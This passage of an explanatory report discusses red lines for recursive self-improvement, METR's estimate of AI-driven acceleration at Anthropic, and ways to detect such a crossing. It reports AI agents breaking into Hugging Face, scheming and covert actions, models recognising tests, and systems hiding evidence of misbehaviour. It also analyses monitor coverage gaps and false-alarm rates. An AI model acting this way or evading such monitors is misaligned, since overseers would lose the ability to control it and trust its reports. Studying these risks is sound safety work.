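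Ball wants laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". He opposes a ban on weak recursion, although he expects such recursion to speed up AI progress and raise the risks in areas such as cryptography and chemistry. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specified those tasks, working towards goals that managers had set. If he is right, the estimate is evidence only of weak recursion.

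Ball's distinction settles the easy cases. An engineer using a coding assistant is on the weak side, and a data centre where AI systems plan and train their successors with nobody in charge is on the strong side. The disputed cases are those in between, where AI does most of the planning but a person still gives formal approval. Ball's test for these is practical control, which somebody has to assess. He works for a company that a ban on weak recursion would restrict, though his historical argument doesn't depend on that.

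### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the answer changes what a rule would cover. If the self is the model's weights, an agent that writes itself a better harness has not improved itself, even if it can now do far more. If the self is the whole company, including its staff, software and computers, then every successful AI company has been improving itself since it was founded. The Institute for Security and Technology takes an intermediate view, expecting recursive self-improvement to come from compounding gains in models, tools and the software that connects agents.

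Salvaggio borrows a test from a technical paper, which describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. For code, the signal can be a program that checks whether the code works. No comparable signal exists yet for choosing a research direction. Salvaggio expects a loop without fresh input to narrow until it repeats itself.

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, told the Harvard Gazette that somebody has to decide what counts as a "better" AI, and that a developer might ask each new AI to refine the definition. After a few generations, the AIs could be very different from what their makers wanted. Zittrain adds that this also shows how hard it is to get such a process going. This suggests that anyone drafting a rule should pay more attention to how results are judged than to how code is written, because whoever judges the results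 steers later development.

### One project, several stopping points

Imagine a company that hands over its research in four steps:

- *Reviewed code.* Its model writes most of the code, and engineers check every change.
- *Chosen experiments.* The model decides which experiments to run, within a fixed budget of computing time, and interprets the results.
- *Approved successor.* The model designs a successor and trains it after a manager signs off on the plan.
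- *Unapproved run.* The successor begins training another model on computers that nobody allotted to it.

Almost everyone would want the company to stop at the unapproved run. The proposals differ on whether it should have stopped earlier.

A rule that requires human approval of each training run lets an AI system do any amount of the research, and even train its successor, as long as a person approves the runs. An auditor can easily check compliance by comparing the list of runs with the list of signatures. But research experiments often consist of training small models. If those runs count, the company breaks the rule as soon as the model chooses its own experiments, unless one approval can cover the whole budget. The rule would therefore need a minimum size, and the company could then do a lot of its research just below it. Approval may also involve little review, since a manager with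 one afternoon to read a 400-page training plan will probably sign it.

Requiring practical human understanding addresses the problem of the hurried manager. The company would have to stop at the successor if its staff couldn't explain what the plan changed and why, or had no real opportunity to reject it. This requirement is close to Ball's line and comes nearest to the underlying fear that people will lose the ability to direct what happens. It is also much harder to check than a signature. The National Law Review suggests a model from finance, where regulators have long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems, and recommends more oversight as a system's autonomy grows. An inspector could at least question a named supervisor about the last plan they approved.

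Measured speed-up is a poor measure of who is in charge, so a red line based on it could stop the company at any step or at none. If AI-written code that engineers reviewed were enough to double the rate of progress, the company would reach a line set at double speed while its engineers still understood every change. If the model ran all the research but worked no faster than the people it replaced, the company would never reach the line, even after the unapproved run. Speed still matters because faster progress leaves people less time to notice mistakes, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use it in their thresholds.

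When a full-autonomy rule applies depends on whether it bans an act or an ability. A ban on the act applies only once a model develops a successor without human approval. Anthropic's definition, however, covers any system *capable* of fully autonomous development. A model that designed and trained its successor with no human contribution except a signature could presumably have done so without the signature, so it would already meet this definition when it built the approved successor. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) also defines RSI as an ability, in this case to build better versions "without human guidance".

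| Where to draw the line | First step over the line |
|---|---|
| Human approval of each training run | Unapproved run; chosen experiments, if small runs count |
| Practical human understanding | Approved successor, if staff cannot follow the plan |
| Measured speed-up | Any step, or none |
| Full autonomy as an act | Unapproved run |
| Full autonomy as an ability | Approved successor |
| Beijing wording (approval and assistance) | Approved successor, if a signature is not assistance |
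| Institute for Security and Technology's definition of RSI | When the successor starts improving AI in turn, approved or not |

The Chinese essay proposes rules that get stricter at each of five levels, rather than a single stopping point. Ordinary research assistance, such as the reviewed code, needs no special rules. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and leave logs. A system that forms its own hypotheses, like the model choosing experiments, gets limited resources and compulsory outside testing. A system that does most of the research, like the approved successor, needs a special licence and continuous audits. At the fifth level, full RSI, the essay would prohibit unsupervised development in principle and allow experiments only with the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

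Huxiu's essay also proposes four "gates", which control what a system may modify, what resources it may use, who evaluates its work and who approves major changes. The evaluation gate is the most original, because it would stop one system from running the whole loop. In the example, the model that designed the successor could not also decide whether the successor was good enough. However, this raises Salvaggio's question again, because agents are often many instances of one model. If a second instance does the judging, it is unclear whether the company has separated evaluation from design. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt it, since agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone found one another and cooperated.

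The Institute for Security and Technology returned to the problem in December 2026 with *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations is sensible because the four steps in the example differ in how much the company lets the model decide, and the model could be equally capable at all of them.

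### What researchers think of such a line

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had published on self-improvement or because another participant recommended them, so the sample overrepresents people who take the subject seriously.

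Participants nevertheless disagreed about red lines, even under a mild definition. The interviewers had defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which is closer to a trigger threshold than to a ban.

Participants' expectations differed by employer more clearly than their views on red lines did. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The objections to red lines that Field and colleagues attribute to particular participants all come from current or former company researchers and from nonprofit staff, but these quotations are too few to show that academics favoured red lines. Still, some of the best-informed objections come from people whose employers a red line would restrict.

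Participants named three obstacles. The first was specification, which involves a trade-off between making a red line measurable and making it track the danger. Self-improvement is especially hard to specify because ordinary programming tools already improve other programs. One participant gave the example of a compiler, which makes code run faster as it translates it into machine instructions. The other two obstacles were verification and enforcement. A company researcher expected that getting developers to prove their compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

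The remaining obstacle was timing, since a red line can come too early or too late to be useful. One company researcher thought AI might reach a threshold such as automated coding without much happening, which would make the threshold look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency through compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research and on the models it uses internally. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but the detailed results identify only five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Participants could also support both transparency and a red line. They had reason to want more information, because half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves.

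The study is better evidence of the arguments people make than of how many people hold each view. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort participants' positions, including those on red lines. The interviews also took place before the break-ins of July 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Is it too early for a line?

Recent history supports the worry about drift. A rule written in 2024 might reasonably have set the limit at AI writing half of a company's code. AI has since passed that mark at Anthropic, by the company's own figures, but people still run its research, so the rule would have stopped work at the wrong point. It might also have missed real danger at a company where AI wrote little code but chose all the experiments.

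Supporters of an early line can accept this and choose a better measure. A rule about who proposes, judges and approves each change tracks the danger better than one about the percentage of code written by AI, because it directly concerns human control. It is harder to audit, but companies can't satisfy it merely by improving a score.

They also argue that waiting for a clear signal is a mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology predicts in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that RSI will build up through many small gains rather than a single breakthrough, so there may be no obvious moment to act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which is funding the initiative with $875,000, expects RSI to compress years of AI development into days. His forecast is extreme, and the case for preparing early doesn't depend on it.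 The Chinese essay makes the more modest point that automation also makes people worse at noticing risks, so they may miss the warning they are waiting for.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, add that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. This doesn't answer the objection that a threshold may be badly chosen, but it is a reason not to leave the matter to developers until the science improves, since they would be choosing the thresholds in the meantime.

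The stronger objection is that a red line could block useful work, including safety research. Ball points out that every leading company relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen security and study how models work. In one Anthropic experiment that @IT describes, nine instances of Claude spent five days proposing ideas for keeping AI aligned with human intentions, testing them and evaluating the results. People had set the research question and the method of evaluation, while Claude designed the individual experiments. A red line against AI choosing experiments would forbid this work, but one against unapproved runs would allow it. The essay's five levels would also allow it, but would require outside tests and limits on resources.

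Some people would rather prepare for several outcomes than choose a line now. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report by the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, recommends research into verification and government monitoring of computing power. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents the report's proposals, says transparency is needed because much of the best information about automated research stays inside companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, endorsed the general approach. In *Import AI 468* (2026), he argues that the fewer options people have for dealing with recursive self-improvement, the worse the outcomes will be.

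Nobody can place a line sensibly without knowing how much of the research AI already directs, so better information would help people on both sides of the argument. But a duty to report does not oblige anyone to stop. If a company reported an unapproved run to train a successor model and no rule covered it, officials would have to agree on a response while the next model was already in training.

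## How close is AI development to running without humans?

People still direct AI development at the leading companies, but AI seems to have roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined the company's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In an assessment dated 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

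### What METR measured

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and counts of code. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to passages that thezvi quotes.

The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect a change of pace, analysts fit one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.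 If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

METR found this ratio for the period since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying, more plainly, that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about the evidence.

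Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One could still argue from the public models alone, thezvi thinks, that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal scores make that argument much harder to defend. A regulator who tests only released products would therefore notice a change of pace late.

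### Why METR credits AI and not bigger computers

Developers improve models by using more computing power in training and by using it more efficiently. Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the speed-up only if it began growing faster. METR compared the periods before and after that date and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

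Other possible causes of the acceleration include more staff, more computing power for experiments and better training data. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but Infobae notes that this figure is very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The share is uncertain partly because nobody can observe how Anthropic would work in 2026 without Claude. METR had to infer the difference from interviews, surveys and records of who contributed to which advances. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

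### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

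The missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Readers can follow the argument based on the index, but they can't properly test it against Epoch's public index because too few benchmarks link the two sets of scores. However, METR kept the right to disclose which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

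McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The reason is serious, but it also suits a company with trade secrets that was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

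Full publication might not have settled the matter either. METR says much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Under a separate arrangement announced in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees continuing access and accepted tighter limits on what it could redact, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

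### Has Anthropic met its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. In the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The November filing that Zinner quotes treats the threshold as met. If that wording is the later of the two, Anthropic came to agree with Cotra within weeks.

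The measured speed-up alone does not settle the dispute. The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its confidence interval extends well above and below that figure. Applying the policy also requires an estimate of how fast progress would be without significant help from AI. If the old pace was 1 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase to 1.9, AI added 0.72 and other causes added 0.18. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI would have raised it by a factor of only about 1.6.

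Cotra would reply that good ideas get harder to find, so the pace would have slowed without AI. If the pace would have fallen to 0.95, AI has doubled it after all. But METR notes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

The policy's wording, "observe or expect", supports Cotra's position because Anthropic does not have to wait for a measured doubling. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Still, a company that measures 1.9 and sees no obstacle ahead would find it hard to explain why it did not expect to reach 2.

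METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and said Anthropic had overlooked that AI might substantially accelerate research before it could do all the work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR later judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

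McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" on how fast the company is progressing, where it stands under the policy, and new security measures.

### How much faster are the researchers working?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

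growth in capability = growth in computing power + growth in efficiency

Suppose computing power and efficiency each grow at a rate of 1, so capability grows at a rate of 2. For capability growth to double to 4 while computing power still grows at 1, efficiency must grow at 3, three times its old rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress in efficiency depends on the square root of each. If experiments get no extra computing power, tripling the growth in efficiency takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra then raises the ninefold estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the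 outside world.

The result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's employees reported, but the match is weak support. METR has doubts about the polls, and the model is very sensitive to the weight given to labour relative to experiments. A threefold gain would need only about five times the labour if labour had twice the weight of experiments, but 27 times if the weights were reversed.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, tried to estimate the researchers' speed-up from the amount of code they produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under all of Kwa's models. He noted that some colleagues disagreed.

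One objection is that other work would become the bottleneck. If a researcher spends half the day coding and half planning, and cannot use more code without more planning, then AI that made the coding instant could at most double their output. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that researchers have changed how they work, or that much of the extra code adds little. A commenter on Kwa's post gave an example of the latter, in which a team uses AI to test many more product ideas but finds good ones no more often than before.

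| What it measures | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of benchmark progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, using AECI |
| Employees' productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 rate | Anthropic's count |
| Researchers' output, inferred from the code | More than 2 times | Kwa's models |
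| Researchers' speed, inferred from the benchmark pace | About 10 times | Cotra's model |

Surveys elsewhere produced much smaller numbers. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents to its survey of AI use gave median estimates that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. People can finish a task three times as fast without tripling the value of their work, for example because they take on less important tasks. METR gave reasons to doubt even these figures.

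### OpenAI's first "High" rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a safety report on two new models. It rates the stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, which means the model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. OpenAI describes Astra as the first model with this rating that it has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached the level earlier.

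According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI used five tests. The initial stage had two, which asked the model to find out why a real OpenAI experiment had failed and to write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip. The three harder tests asked it to speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build models for machine-learning competitions.

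On the training-speed test, Astra cut training time by an average of about 43 per cent and Sol by about 15 per cent, according to therandomarchivist's personal blog, *2027*. The difference is substantial, but all five tests gave the model a problem that someone else had chosen, so they provide little evidence about whether it could decide what was worth researching. Thezvi considers the tests too narrow by themselves but adequate together with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

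OpenAI released Astra to customers the same day, which its 2025 framework permits for models rated High if they have suitable safeguards. The company said it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. It was partly guarding against a model that secretly corrupts research, for instance by altering test results or misleading researchers about an experiment. It also considered that a research agent might obtain login details or model weights and run without authorisation. Thezvi welcomed OpenAI's openness about the rating but doubted the safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

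OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the same model for slides, spreadsheets and legal work, so a ban on systems with this level of research ability would also take an ordinary office product off the market. A rule about how companies use such models in their own research is therefore more practical than a ban on building them.

### What AI can and cannot do alone

The companies' own measures also suggest that AI does a great deal of research under human direction. Anthropic's automation index showed Claude leading 26 per cent of research and development work in August, and AI at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent. Around 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform, according to therandomarchivist.

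The collaboration matters more than the 26 per cent, which could not have doubled the pace alone. AI must also have sped up the tasks that people led. Anthropic likewise told METR that AI accelerates research mainly by assisting people. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could handle well-defined tasks under human direction. By August its research agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human, but running time doesn't measure useful results. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* pairs that goal with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company: "fully autonomous RSI [recursive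 self-improvement] is not happening today".

An October experiment called RSI Arena came closer to testing autonomous development. According to therandomarchivist, researchers gave ten AI agents a basic language model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned the model into a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the starting model and a reference assistant. But people had already put the starting model through the first stage of training, and the agents were building a well-understood kind of product.

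AI's ability to choose good experiments is harder to test. On the TasteVal benchmark, one measure of AI research judgement had recently doubled about every three months. A stricter measure, based on the quality of the final result under a fixed budget, doubled every 14.6 months. Forecasts based on the first measure could therefore give a much earlier date for full automation than forecasts based on the second.

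### Which doubts survive the November findings?

Before November, many researchers doubted that AI was speeding up development much. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim meant that AI helped as much as giving every employee four hours of working time for each hour that passed, including time for meetings and thinking. The article called this very unlikely. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

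METR's estimate seriously weakens these doubts. Its range extends down to 1.3, but its central value is far higher. The estimate also weakens the argument that slow experiments and meetings would cancel out any gain from faster coding, at least for the kinds of task the index measures. It does not confirm the polls' figure of 12 times.

The strongest remaining objection is that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily than on open-ended work, so scores could rise faster than usefulness. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says that Anthropic's index probably also contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. METR acknowledges the bias towards checkable tasks, but adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

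Anthropic may also have been catching up. Thezvi points out that it used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but the two companies' latest models are level. A company that gains resources and copies proven methods can speed up for a while without AI improving itself. Similar data from OpenAI would help test this explanation, but thezvi found too few points on OpenAI's own index to tell whether its progress had accelerated. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its results can't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

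Revenue growth is a poor substitute for such data. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Combined growth would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, which made Anthropic a larger part of the total.

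The November findings also don't show whether gains compound, with each one making the next come sooner. METR's second line is steeper than the first but still straight, so it describes a faster but steady pace. Cotra argues that even a steady pace requires more and more help from AI as ideas get harder to find. However, hiring and more computing power also offset that difficulty, and outsiders cannot separate their effects from AI's without the data that Anthropic removed. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would suggest compounding if it continued.

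Forecasters still reacted strongly. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timetable forward on 10 November, mainly because of METR's assessment. According to therandomarchivist, all six of the group's researchers now thought that an AI able to automate all coding and match the best human researchers' judgement would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. One of the group's extrapolations put the chance at 65 per cent, assuming that the recent pace would continue. The estimate of that pace is based on about a year of scores from one company.

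## How could a crossing be detected?

More people can see evidence of copying and resource acquisition than of self-improvement. An AI system that copies itself needs a network and a server, which often belong to somebody else, and one that gathers resources has to open accounts or move money. Self-improvement can happen entirely on a developer's own computers, so most of the evidence is in records that only the developer holds. METR, for example, could estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models only because Anthropic opened its records.

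| Where a sign could appear | Who sees it | Line it suits best | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developer and invited testers | Ability to replicate | Behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Logs of agents' actions | Developer | Resource acquisition | Unmonitored sessions; agents that others run |
| Movement of weights | Developer's security staff | Replication of company-hosted models | Copies of published models |
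| Measures of research speed | Developer and outsiders it admits | Self-improvement | Who directs the work |
| Customer checks and usage | Cloud companies | Replication on rented servers | Hacked or privately owned machines |
| Payments and accounts | Banks and online services | Resource acquisition | Small sums; stolen accounts |
| Incident reports | Regulators, victims, sometimes the public | Any line, after the event | Incidents that nobody noticed |

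### Tests before release

A test of self-copying can show that a model has crossed a red line on capability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, especially if the testers were rushed. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard for outside evaluations says that at least 20 are often necessary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers also often lack access and information. The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

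Rare behaviour is hard to catch in any test. Anthropic found unauthorised break-ins in about one run in 23,500. A tester would need about 70,000 runs under similar conditions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that rare at least once. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that agents choose their own strategies and do not act the same way every time, so a few runs without the behaviour are weak evidence that it won't occur.

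Checks at release also come late. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and the break-ins that came to light in July 2026 all happened during testing.

### When models recognise a test

A test of propensity is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Artificial scenarios often contain giveaways, such as an invented company or a secret file in an unlikely place. A model that notices them might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of ability. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation, and Claude then attacked real organisations.

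Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before they acted. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability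 to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

Suppose, for illustration, that the retrained o3 recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those. An overall rate of 0.4 per cent would then mean a rate of 4 per cent in the tests it did not recognise. If the original model had recognised none, the training would have improved its behaviour roughly threefold instead of thirtyfold.

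*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, however, rates situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and what situation it is in, as "weakly implausible". The soundest study it reviewed found evidence against situational awareness, and in the others a model might have memorised facts about itself. But the review covers models only up to mid-2025, and more generous scoring could change its rating to "weakly plausible". A model can also spot an artificial test without understanding much about itself. The evidence that some models recognise tests is therefore stronger than the evidence on how badly this distorts the results.

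Testers can partly get around the problem by studying ordinary use and reading the reasoning that models write before they act. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not cheat on tasks for the sake of long-term goals. That fits what METR found about the agents at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's experiment depended on reading and trusting the models' written reasoning, and this kind of evidence will be much weaker if that reasoning stops being a good guide to what a model does.

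### Agent logs and the movement of weights

A developer can log every command that an agent runs and every message it sends, and have a second AI system search the logs for problems. Logs are the best place to look for unauthorised resource acquisition because they show both the agent's permissions and what it did with them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents inside the four companies.

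Logs cannot reveal a crossing if they do not record the activity involved. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Agents may also interfere with logs. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

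Security staff can also monitor a model's weights, which are large and rarely need to leave secure storage. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If its servers can send out only one gigabyte a day, a full copy takes 54 days to leave, which gives staff time to notice. This monitoring suits the red line on replication well, but it would not have detected the attack in July 2026, when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face while their weights stayed at OpenAI. It would also miss an agent that installs a published model on somebody else's server.

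### Ten real cases in a million sessions

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions in a day, and in ten of them an agent tries to copy itself or take resources without permission. A monitor catches 99 per cent of such sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are illustrative.

real cases flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Even with a tiny error rate, only about one in a hundred of the monitor's alarms is real, because harmless sessions far outnumber harmful ones.

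If the company's software shut down the whole model at every alarm, a false alarm would shut it down about every minute and a half, and the model would be useless. Ending only the flagged sessions would be much less disruptive. It would interrupt a thousand harmless jobs to stop ten harmful ones, which may be acceptable if the company can restart the jobs, but less so if one of them was running a hospital's booking system.

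Human review avoids most of these interruptions, but at 15 minutes per alarm, about 1,010 alarms take some 250 hours, or the full working day of about 32 people. The agents keep running during the review. The chain of copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues took less than three hours, so a reviewer who reached that alarm at the end of the day would be too late. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may also come to assume the next one is false.

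A sensible compromise is for software to pause the session and cut off its network access immediately, and for a person to decide whether the session can continue. A mistaken pause does little harm, and a reviewer can reverse it. Staff can reserve drastic steps, such as withdrawing a model from every customer, for confirmed cases. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule follows much the same logic.

The company could also make the monitor stricter about what it flags. If that cut false alarms to 100 but the monitor caught only 80 per cent of real cases, reviewers would have a tenth of the work, but two harmful sessions would go undetected. A second check on the flagged sessions is often better. If it kept 95 per cent of the real cases and passed only 1 per cent of the false alarms, about nine real cases and ten false ones would remain. The second check needs different information, such as network records,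 because a monitor that rereads the same log will tend to repeat its mistakes.

The example treats each session as separate, but real cases can come in clusters, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of agents contacting the same unexpected server is a much stronger signal than one odd command in one session, so a monitor that compares sessions could do better than the one in the example. A monitor would do worse against an agent that tries to hide, since developers usually measure catch rates on cases they already know about.

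### Signs of faster research

To detect self-improvement, an assessor needs to know how quickly models are improving, how much of the work AI does, and who chooses and approves the training runs. Most of this information is private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey. METR's later assessment was redacted, so readers cannot see most of the key evidence there either.

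Outsiders can look for the effects of a crossing. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had made such discoveries more frequent. A sudden rise would suggest faster research somewhere, but it would come late and would not show which company was responsible or whether people or AI systems were directing the work.

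Records of computing use are better evidence of who is in charge. A large job on a developer's chips that matches no approved run would be a clear warning that a model had started training a successor on its own. But the records would not show whether anyone had understood the approved runs.

### Cloud companies, banks and online services

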